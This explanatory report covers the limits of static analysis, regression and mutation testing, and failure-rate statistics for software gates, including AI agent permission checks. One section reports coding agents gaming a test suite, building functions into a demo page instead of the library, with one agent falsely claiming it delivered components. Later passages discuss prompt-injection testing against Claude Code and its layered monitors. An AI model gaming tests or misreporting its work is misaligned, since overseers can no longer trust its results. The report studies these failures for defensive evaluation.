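Researchers can measure what analysers miss by running them on code with known faults. Habib and Pradel did this in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018) with three bug detectors and 594 bugs from 15 Java projects. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), the detectors missed 95.5% of the bugs. Some of the missed bugs were specific to the program's purpose and matched no general pattern. A wrong refund limit would be a bug of this kind.

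Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested six static analysis tools in 2022 on 192 real vulnerabilities in C programs (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*). The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities, and the 47% was the best result under the most lenient way of counting. Combining tools reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points. Earlier evaluations had reported detection rates of around 80% for some tools on artificial bugs that researchers had inserted into code. Lipp and colleagues suggest that inserted bugs are easier to detect because they usually change a single instruction. A vendor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the bugs came from.

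The largest recent test included repaired code as a control, which these studies lacked. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects, dating from 2016 to 2025. They ran three widely used analysers and counted a version as flagged if the tool gave at least one relevant warning in the files that the repair changed. A tool that recognises vulnerabilities should flag many more vulnerable versions than repaired ones.

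| Analyser | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep, 170 rules | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Only the 2024 release of Infer did so. CodeQL's newest release flags almost three times as many vulnerable versions as the 2021 release, but the share of repaired versions it flags has risen just as fast. The 2026 release gave no counted warning for 79.3% of the vulnerable versions, and many of the warnings it did give were probably unrelated to the vulnerability. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, the 2024 release warned about the same line before and after a repair, because the repair fixed something else and left that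 line unchanged.

The scoring is crude because a warning about a repaired version may point to a different, real fault, and a warning outside the changed files doesn't count. Tang and colleagues also looked closely at the projects where scores had fallen most between two years. There, only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings touched a line that the repair had changed. These were extreme cases, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The researchers traced some misses to rules that didn't describe the fault, and others to code that the tools never analysed.

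The second cause is easy to overlook because the tool may still report success. Every Semgrep run was reported as successful, but in 79% of them the tool also logged that it couldn't parse some of the code or had run out of time on a rule. In 109 runs, it scanned no files. One Infer run on QEMU, a program that simulates computer hardware, was also reported as successful with no warnings, although its log showed that the original attempt had captured no source files.

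Upgrading a static analyzer can also make it miss vulnerabilities it used to detect. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 114 CodeQL versions in which 21 vulnerabilities that one version detected were missed after a version change.

Static analysers are still useful. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* reports the defects that CodeQL found in open-source software for embedded devices, and analysers can also find faults that tests miss. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, had coding agents built on GPT-4o-mini write or repair security-sensitive code. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available tests but was still insecure. In one case, an agent added a length check to a program that built a system command from outside input, but left the unsafe command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs. However,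 the team reviewed only code that a static analyser or a scoring formula had flagged, so the 170 cases exclude any flaw that both missed.

### When the analyser is the gate

These tools usually produce warnings that a programmer can ignore, but the Linux kernel enforces the results of one analyser, the eBPF verifier. Linux lets users load small eBPF programs that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. An error in one of these programs could compromise the whole machine, so the verifier examines each program first, and the kernel refuses to load it unless every path the verifier explores passes its safety checks. A false alarm therefore blocks a safe program, and a missed fault can let an unsafe one run in the kernel.

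The verifier tracks the possible values of each register, a storage slot for one number, using four kinds of interval and a record of which of its binary digits are known. Like the interval analysis of the refund gate, it doesn't track how two registers relate. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a safe program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space. The first piece takes up between 0 and 800 bytes, and the second can use only what is left, so the two always fit. The verifier separately calculates that the second piece's starting position and its length are each between 0 and 800 bytes. It therefore treats byte 1,600 as reachable and rejects the program.

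Misses are more serious, and the part of the verifier that tracks values has been a source of several high-profile vulnerabilities. Vishwanathan and colleagues built Agni, a tool that translates this part of the kernel's source code into logical formulas and checks whether each operation is sound. They applied it to 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. The newer versions passed, but the older ones contained 27 previously unknown bugs, which unrelated changes had since fixed. For about 97% of the unsound cases, Agni could produce a program of at most three instructions whose real values fell outside the verifier's description.

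That result had to be maintained as the kernel changed. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports that some operations were unsound on their own and gave correct results only because a later, shared step repaired them. This dependence made the proofs harder to compute. A conference talk, *Agni*, reports that checking took 2.5 hours for kernel version 4.14 but weeks for version 6.4, and that the checks for versions 6.5 to 6.8 timed out. The team then corrected the operations in Linux. According to Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni*, the kernel's automated checks now include Agni.

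A valid proof did not rule out a fault that had troubled Linux users for more than three years. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, explain it with a register that can only hold 15. The verifier's binary record shows this, but its interval is 0 to 15. The program then reaches a branch that runs only if the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it treated the branch as possible and narrowed the interval to 0 to 10. When it then combined this with the binary record, it got a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. This impossible range meant that the branch could never run, but the verifier reset the register to "any value" and kept analysing the branch. It could then reject a safe program because of code that would never run.

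Agni's proof, which by then extended to version 7.1-rc1, doesn't cover branches whose condition no real value can satisfy. It shows that any real value that satisfies a branch's condition stays within the verifier's description, and when there are no such values, this is true whatever the verifier does. Bugs in handling these branches cause false blocks rather than misses, but false blocks can also do harm. In one reported incident, the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of servers lost connectivity. The paper adds a quick test for such contradictions, with an average overhead of 1.48%, and the Linux developers have adopted its central operation.

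Attempts to make a verifier reject fewer safe programs can lead to unsafe ones being accepted. In one research system, when the verifier rejects a program, the user can submit a proof that the program is safe, and a second piece of kernel code checks the proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that proof checker, some of which could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement with its own machine-checked proof.

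All of Agni's results concern value tracking, which made up roughly 2,100 lines of the verifier in version 5.19. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody had yet made a comprehensive formal study of the whole verifier, which changes with every kernel release. So it is an overstatement to say that the eBPF verifier has been proved sound, even though researchers have studied few analysers as closely.

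### A timeout that allows refunds

Suppose the refund shop's payment database is sometimes slow, and a programmer who doesn't want to keep customers waiting changes the end of the gate:

```
try:
    spent = ledger.refunds_today(customer)
except Timeout:
    log("payment database timed out")
    return ALLOW
if spent + amount > 500:
    return BLOCK("over the daily limit")
return ALLOW
```

The gate now fails open, so during an outage a verified customer can receive one refund of up to $200 after another.

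A general-purpose analyser reports no fault in this code, because the code catches a specific error, records it and returns a value of the right type. Lipp and colleagues found that analysers were relatively good at detecting mishandled errors, but a typical fault in that category is a missing check that makes the program crash, and this code doesn't crash. *QLCoder* (2025) counts 64 types of weakness that CodeQL's supplied security queries cover, but no general query could include the fact that in this shop `ALLOW` pays out money and `BLOCK` doesn't. The clean report is accurate, but it covers only the properties that the tool's rules check.

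The shop can add its own rule that no path may lead from an error to `ALLOW`. To check it, the analyser builds a graph of which lines can run after which, then follows the arrows from each error handler. In the code above, it reaches `return ALLOW` two lines later and reports the path.

A simpler rule, "no error handler may contain `return ALLOW`", would also catch this version. But it would miss a handler that sets `spent = 0` and lets the gate continue. The customer would then appear to have received no refunds that day, and the gate would return `ALLOW` from its last line, outside the handler. The path rule catches this second version, but it also raises a false alarm on a handler that waits a second, repeats the query successfully and then applies the limit as usual. The shop would have to review that alarm or write an exception into the rule.

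The path rule can also miss faults. If the database library handles the timeout internally and returns 0, the gate's code has no error handler for the rule to start from. Some tools may not follow errors properly, since Meyer lists exceptions among the features that a new analyser may not handle at first. A simple precaution is to put the defect into a copy of the gate and confirm that the rule reports it. Tang and colleagues also advise checking a tool's logs for parsing problems before relying on a clean result, because a rule can't flag a path in a file that the analyser failed to read.

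## What a passing regression suite shows

A regression suite runs the gate instead of analyzing its code. Each test supplies an input, such as a verified customer's request for a $50 refund, and compares the gate's answer with a stored expected answer. How much a pass shows about other inputs depends on how the tested inputs relate to those the gate will receive, and on whether the expected answers are right.

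### Dijkstra's remark and its exceptions

Dijkstra (1970) gave the best-known statement of the limits of testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*, when he wrote that it can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's argument was narrower than the quotation suggests, because he held that testing can't establish correctness while the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, and that a convincing demonstration has to use its internal structure.

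The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some exceptions to the claim in its title. If a function has few enough inputs, trying them all proves it correct. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that the function is right for every member of a class if it is right for one, and then test one member of each class.

Some gates are small enough to test completely. Suppose a gate decides from four facts: whether an action reads, writes or deletes; whether it affects the test system or the live one; which of three roles the user has; and whether a manager has approved it. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. The team can write down the intended answer for each in a table and test all 36. If the gate uses no other information, such as the time of day, and always answers the same input in the same way, a full pass shows that it follows the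 table, but not that the table is correct.

The refund gate has far more inputs, but exhaustive testing may still be feasible. If amounts were always whole cents from $0 to $1,000, and the day's refunds always totaled between $0 and $500, there would be about ten billion combinations, counting verified and unverified customers separately. At a million tests a second, a computer would finish in under three hours. But nobody can write ten billion expected answers by hand, so a second program would have to supply them, and it could contain the same mistake as the gate. The calculation also excludes negative amounts, but nothing in the shop stops them from reaching the gate.

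### Four tests that reach every branch

Most teams write a small number of tests and measure their coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the statements that run. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so a test suite has to make every `if` come out both true and false. These four tests do that for the refund gate:

| Test | Verified | Refunded today | Amount | Expected answer |
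|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | $0 | $50 | `BLOCK` |
| 2 | Yes | $0 | $250 | `BLOCK` |
| 3 | Yes | $400 | $150 | `BLOCK` |
| 4 | Yes | $0 | $50 | `ALLOW` |

All four pass. They run every statement, take every branch and follow all four paths through the code, so a coverage tool reports 100%.

Now the agent requests a refund of minus $300 for a verified customer who has had no refunds that day. Minus 300 is not above 200, and 0 plus minus 300 is not above 500, so the gate returns `ALLOW`. Suppose the payment system pays nothing for a negative refund but the ledger records it anyway. The customer's total for the day is now minus $300, so the gate will allow four refunds of $200, which bring the recorded total to $500 when the shop has paid out $800.

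The interval analysis described earlier can find this fault, but coverage can't, because the fault is a missing check and coverage counts only code that exists. The policy has no clause about negative amounts, so a tester who wrote a test for each clause would probably not think to test them.

### Mutants that survive

Mutation testing is a stricter way to judge a suite. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as an altered number, a reversed condition or a missing function call. It runs the suite on every mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. A surviving mutant is a specific error the programmer could have made without any test failing.

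Here are six mutants of the refund gate:

| Change to the code | Result with the four tests | Added test that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove `not` from the identity check | Killed by tests 1 and 4 | None needed |
| Remove `+ amount` from the daily total | Killed by test 3 | None needed |
| `amount > 200` becomes `amount >= 200` | Survives | $200, none today: `ALLOW` |
| The limit of 200 becomes 240 | Survives | $201, none today: `BLOCK` |
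| `> 500` becomes `>= 500` | Survives | $150 after $350 today: `ALLOW` |
| The limit of 500 becomes 540 | Survives | $151 after $350 today: `BLOCK` |

The four original tests kill two of the six mutants. They pass with any limit on a single refund from $50 to just under $250, so they are weak evidence that the limit is $200. The four added tests check values on either side of each limit and kill the other four mutants.

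The gate still allows a refund of minus $300. These mutants all change existing code, and none corresponds to the missing check. A tool with a wider range of changes might do better. If it replaced `amount` with its absolute value, only a test with a negative amount could distinguish the mutant from the original, and whoever wrote that test would have to decide how the gate should handle negative amounts. The gate should block them, so the fix is a new line in the gate that refuses any amount of zero or less, and a ninth test that requests minus $300 and expects `BLOCK`.

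A perfect mutation score may also be out of reach, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a loop counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10, changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference, so no test can kill that mutant. No tool can recognise every such case, so a person has to examine the surviving mutants.

### How well the scores predict fault detection

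Researchers have long disagreed about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants (deliberately inserted faults) it detected. Larger suites tend to score higher on both, so they also compared suites of equal size. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, the correlation between coverage and mutants detected was at least 0.80 when they ignored size and close to zero when they held it fixed. The correlation fell less for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 by one of their two measures. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness little better than simple ones. They concluded that low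 coverage can reveal code that needs more tests, but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues' *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) reported a strong correlation between coverage and the number of mutants a suite killed. They compared suites from many different projects, reasoning that developers usually have one suite to judge rather than several for the same program. Statement coverage was the best predictor of mutants killed.

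Gopinath and Holmes later worked on the disagreement together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading, because developers don't pick tests at random and the method can hide a real relationship. In its data, 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the available tests caught one fault. Because so few suites missed it, even a perfect measure could not have reached a correlation above 0.56.

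The team then built suites more realistically, adding a test only if it raised coverage, and tried them on 231 real faults. These suites detected more faults than random suites of the same size. Once coverage was complete, it was no longer useful for choosing tests, but adding tests to kill mutants continued to improve detection. The refund gate follows the same pattern on a tiny scale. Four tests completed its coverage, and the surviving mutants led to four more.

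Work on faults from real projects also gives mixed results. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study by Kochhar and colleagues of two large systems, in which coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one and strongly in the other. It seems reasonable to use coverage to find untested parts of a gate, but not to measure the gate's safety.

### Tests written by AI

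Coding agents now write many of the tests as well as the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests from 11 language models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more of the real bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings), but the relationship was weak among suites from the same model. When the models saw the faulty code, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection however the researchers compared the suites. High coverage from AI-written tests is therefore least informative if the gate already contains the fault the tests should find.

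*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the harder job of writing a complete test suite for each of 165 applications from a detailed specification, without seeing the code. The researchers then ran each suite on an average of 74 mutants per application, each designed to break a single requirement.

| Model behind the agent | Mutants killed | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
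|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents mostly understood the specifications, since nearly all the better models' tests were valid and their own programs worked well. But the tests left many requirements unchecked. In one case, a command had to accept several file paths and the mutant ignored all but the first. One suite killed this mutant by trying two paths, but another tried only one and missed it. Giving the agents the working program to experiment with did not change their scores. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from its lowest setting to its highest increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5%. The team deliberately made the mutants hard to kill, and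 73% of them fail only one test in the reference suite, so the scores are not comparable with those from an ordinary mutation tool. But a gate with one broken rule is much like one of these mutants.

Counting tests is no better than measuring coverage. *Beyond Code Generation*, a review by Bhati (2026), describes a study of agents repairing real software. Many of the tests the agents wrote only showed what the program did and checked little. The agents wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved.

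### Where the expected answers come from

A test needs a way to tell whether the result was right. Testers call this the oracle, and it can be a stored answer, a second program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues, describes the lack of automated oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing. For example, it is harder to determine the right answer to each of a million refund requests than to generate the requests.

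*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a reliable oracle can take. The researchers studied AtCoder, a programming contest site that accepts an entry if it passes a hidden official test suite. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent received the problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs meant to expose faulty programs. The agent didn't see the official tests or the entries under study. The researchers ran its tests on 20,375 accepted programs. They used eight accepted solutions to produce the expected output for each input, and further programs to settle disagreements. A separate checker rejected inputs that broke the rules of the problem.

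With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, 729 accepted programs repeatedly failed a test that fitted the rules. In 125 of these cases, nearly all from a single problem, a wider vote among accepted programs showed that the expected output was wrong and the failing program was right. Another 15 failures came from harmless rounding differences. The remaining 589 programs, 2.9% of those tested, were faulty even though the official suites had accepted them. Four other agents found additional faulty programs, bringing the total to 906. These figures are minimums because they exclude any faults that every agent's tests missed.

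Because of the rule about legal inputs, the researchers dropped 1,094 programs across the five agents that had failed only on inputs the problem statement excluded. This is fair in a contest, where entrants may assume that inputs follow the stated rules, but a gate's inputs come with no such guarantee. An agent can request a refund of minus $300 even if the request makes no sense, so the suite needs tests for nonsensical requests as well.

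### When code and tests share an error

Suppose a model makes the mistake in AWS's refund example and writes `amount < 500` for a limit of "$500 or less". If the same model then writes the tests, it may well include one that requires the gate to refuse a refund of exactly $500. The suite would then pass even though both the code and the test contradict the policy.

This can happen because the model repeats its misreading of the policy, or because it treats the code as a description of what the program should do. Zhao and colleagues document the second cause in a Java method that should report two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if their types differ. The faulty version returned "not equal" whenever the types differed. A model shown the corrected version wrote a test expecting "abc" in one type to equal "abc" in the other, but when shown the faulty version,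 it wrote a test expecting them to be unequal. The second test passes only while the bug is present, so fixing the method will make the test fail, as if the fix had introduced a bug.

The evidence for repeated misreadings is less direct. The insecure code that Bai and colleagues found behind passing tests came from seven agent systems, all built on GPT-4o-mini. Different systems produced similar insecure solutions. Some systems had a second copy of the model review the work, but in the confirmed cases this didn't stop the fault. The systems also shared prompts and tasks, so the study can't show how much of the similarity came from the model. GPT-4o-mini is also old and weak by current standards. The most common failure, at 48.2%, was leaving out a necessary protection. As with the negative refund, a suite catches such an omission only if someone has thought to test for it.

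Tests are less likely to share the gate's errors if a different model or a person writes them, though Yu and colleagues' handwritten rules for checking an airline gate still shared a mistake with it. It also helps to write the expected answers from the policy before any person or model looks at the code. For a small gate, a person can check the answers at each limit in a few minutes.

### Satisfying the tests without doing the job

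An agent that can run the tests while it works may produce something that passes them but isn't what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to recreate an interactive data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs could call. The researchers scored the work with 222 tests, which operated a small demonstration page because a table's behaviour is visible only when something displays it. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which ones passed, but not how they worked.

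In the six runs without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The agent in the remaining run never used the tests and scored 161. But in 7 of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had written at least one major function, such as sorting or column resizing, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version of that function was unused or missing. One run had no library, although the agent's final message claimed to have delivered its components.

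The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed after they emptied the library's resizing code. When they did the same in a Claude run whose page really used the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. The study covered only two models and one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

The same check works for a gate. A developer can replace the body of `refund_gate` with `return ALLOW` in a test copy of the shop, then run the tests that send requests through the whole application. If a test that checks that a forbidden refund fails continues to pass, something other than the gate produced that result.

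### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches customers' machines for attacks and runs partly in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company sends the sensor new detection rules in content files, without changing the sensor's code. A program called the Content Validator acts as a gate, checking each file before release, and this update had passed it.

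CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule introduced in February 2024. The type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the new rules in July required a specific value there. The Content Validator checked the file against the 21-field definition and passed it. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

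CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule with an automated suite of 12 cases, chosen to represent normal use, and all of them had a wildcard in field 21. A stress test and the first few releases to customers also succeeded, again with wildcards. None of these successes was evidence that a rule using the field would work. Higher statement coverage probably wouldn't have helped, because the code that reads field 21 presumably reads the other fields too. The validator also had an oracle problem, because it checked files against a definition that didn't match the sensor.

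CrowdStrike now requires a test with a specific value in every field of every rule type, and it tests each new rule before release instead of relying on a test of the first rule of that type. It also checks at compile time that the number of fields matches the number of inputs, which would have caught the mismatch in February even if no one had thought of the right test.

### Tests that never ran

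A suite can also pass because some of its tests didn't run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate that decided whether new versions of an industrial monitoring system could be released. The gate passed one version after 48 seconds, although it had run only six of its eight consistency checks and neither of its two checks for false alarms. A database wasn't ready, so the affected checks ended in errors, and the gate recorded them as unavailable. It then counted failures only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and reported a pass. The problem lasted about two weeks. The paper doesn't name the system, so outsiders can't inspect it, but the mistake is easy to make in any test script.

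The repair compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It also adds a third result, "unable to determine", which stops the release. The next run failed because it ran only six of the eight checks, the same six that had previously counted as a pass.

### What suites do well

Regression suites are most reliable at catching faults that someone has already found. Once the refund gate has a test for minus $300, a programmer who rewrites the gate and forgets the new check will see that test fail within seconds. The failure comes with an input that reproduces it, whereas a static analyser's warning may be false. A few tests can find a real fault, while a proof may take far more work before it gives any benefit.

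The official AtCoder test suites rejected 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed. Although the suites also accepted hundreds of faulty programs, Xie and colleagues consider them stronger overall. The two sets of tests found different faults, so it makes sense to add an agent's tests to an existing suite rather than replace it.

Suites also keep behaviour stable while the code changes. If the shop replaces its ledger software and all nine tests still pass, the gate still applies the $200 and $500 limits in the tested cases. A suite can also preserve mistakes, because a test with the wrong expected answer will fail when someone corrects the gate. A failing test therefore shows that the gate's output differs from the expected answer, and a person has to check the policy to find out which is wrong. Because the shop chose its nine tests by hand, their results can't show how often the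 gate fails on real requests.

Developers can check that a new test detects the intended fault by running it on the code from before the repair. Jeon did this with 11 tests for the repaired release gate. Six failed on the old version, so they would catch the fault if it returned. The other five passed on both versions and protect behaviour that already worked.

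## Turning test results into failure rates

To estimate how often its gate fails, the refund shop needs more than its nine hand-picked tests. It would have to send the gate many forbidden requests, sampled from the kind the gate will face in use, and count how many get through. The share that gets through estimates the miss rate. Often none get through, but the miss rate may still be above zero.

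### Zero misses in n trials

If a gate misses each forbidden request with probability p, and no trial affects another, it catches all n requests in a test with probability (1 − p)^n. A gate that misses 5% of forbidden requests would get through 20 trials without a miss 36% of the time, so that result is not good evidence against a 5% miss rate. It would get through 100 trials without a miss only 0.6% of the time, so that result is good evidence against a 5% miss rate.

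By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% |
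| 344 | 0.87% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% (one in 10,000) |

The first two sizes are those of Microsoft's 72-case benchmark and Tether's set of 344 agent runs, which later sections cover.

The true rate could be anywhere from zero up to the limit. The 95% describes how often the method works, not the chance that this particular gate's failure rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on how good the gate seemed before the test.

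A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A team that wants to claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 47,000 trials if it sees one miss, instead of the 30,000 it would need with none.

Many evaluations report no such limits. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

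### Misses per day

Multiplying the miss rate by the number of forbidden attempts gives the expected number of misses. If the shop's gate receives 20,000 refund requests a day and 50 of them break the policy, the miss rate applies only to those 50. If the miss rate is at the limit for 72 clean trials, the shop should expect about two misses a day. At the limit for 1,000 clean trials, it should expect about 55 a year, which would cost at most $11,000 if each one pays out no more than $200. The shop might accept that loss, but few companies would accept 55 misses a year from a gate meant to stop database deletions.

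Even at one miss in 10,000, the shop would expect nearly two misses a year. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9999^18,250, or 84%.

The 50 is usually the least certain number in this calculation. The shop can count the actions it blocked, but some of those blocks were mistaken, and nobody has a list of the actions that should have been blocked but weren't.

### What counts as a trial

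A trial tests the gate only if a forbidden action reaches it, which may not happen when the test includes the whole agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions in the material Claude Code reads could make it do something harmful, such as leak private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models had resisted nearly all the attacks, so the gate had almost nothing to catch. The test supports a claim about the model and gate together, but provides very little evidence about the gate's own miss rate.

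A failure rate also depends on how invalid answers are counted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether learned gates detect who has authorised an action, keeps failed and unavailable answers in its totals. One gate, PolicyGuard, gave invalid answers to 67 of the 160 test inputs. Leaving these out would have treated PolicyGuard as if it always gave a usable answer. How they should count in a real system depends on whether the application blocks or allows the action when it can't read the verdict.

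### How the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the requests the gate will face. If all the shop's test requests are for amounts over $200, a clean result covers only those. Suppose that in real use one in ten forbidden requests is of another kind, and the gate misses a fifth of these. The real miss rate is then 2% even if the gate catches every request over $200, and more tests with amounts over $200 would not reveal the misses.

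It also assumes that the trials are independent. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, they would count as one trial, and the upper limit for model and gate together would be 4.1% instead of 0.42%. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With r = 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent trials, and the limit is 2.3%. We can't estimate r from a test with no failures, because all the outcomes are identical, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios. *Same Operation, Different Permission* uses 160 test inputs, made from 40 scenarios with four versions each of who has permission, and states that they are not 160 independent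 scenarios.

The test cases must also play no part in building the gate. A team that tries many versions and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. For example, a gate with a true miss rate of 5% has a 7% chance of no misses in 52 cases. If a team tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one has no misses. The formula would give that version an upper limit of 5.6%, although such a result was likely even if no version was better than the rest. Choosing the version on one set of cases and measuring it once on another avoids this problem.

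Finally, the system must stay the same. A new model, prompt or configuration can change a learned gate's failure rate, and Ulurmak and Kurban recommend tying each evaluation to a fixed version. The rate can also drift without a version change, most clearly when the gate is a person. In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. An average over short sessions would overstate how well people do in long ones.

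### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aircraft and nuclear plants need far lower failure rates than a refund gate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so testing would take even longer.

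They then examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the requirement. But later bugs appear less and less often, and waiting for the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

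The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions each received a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult. Showing that joint failures are rare enough therefore requires measuring them directly, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable system.

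The same caution applies to gates in series. Two gates that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if they fail independently, and up to 10% if they fail on the same attacks. Claude Code's auto mode has two such layers, one that scans incoming material for hostile instructions and one that judges the agent's actions without seeing that material. Anthropic argues that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either one. This is plausible given the design, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two miss rates.

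Other specialists in software reliability reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Littlewood and Strigini argued in a 1993 paper against the claim that ultra-high dependability can be demonstrated. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, although such testing can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

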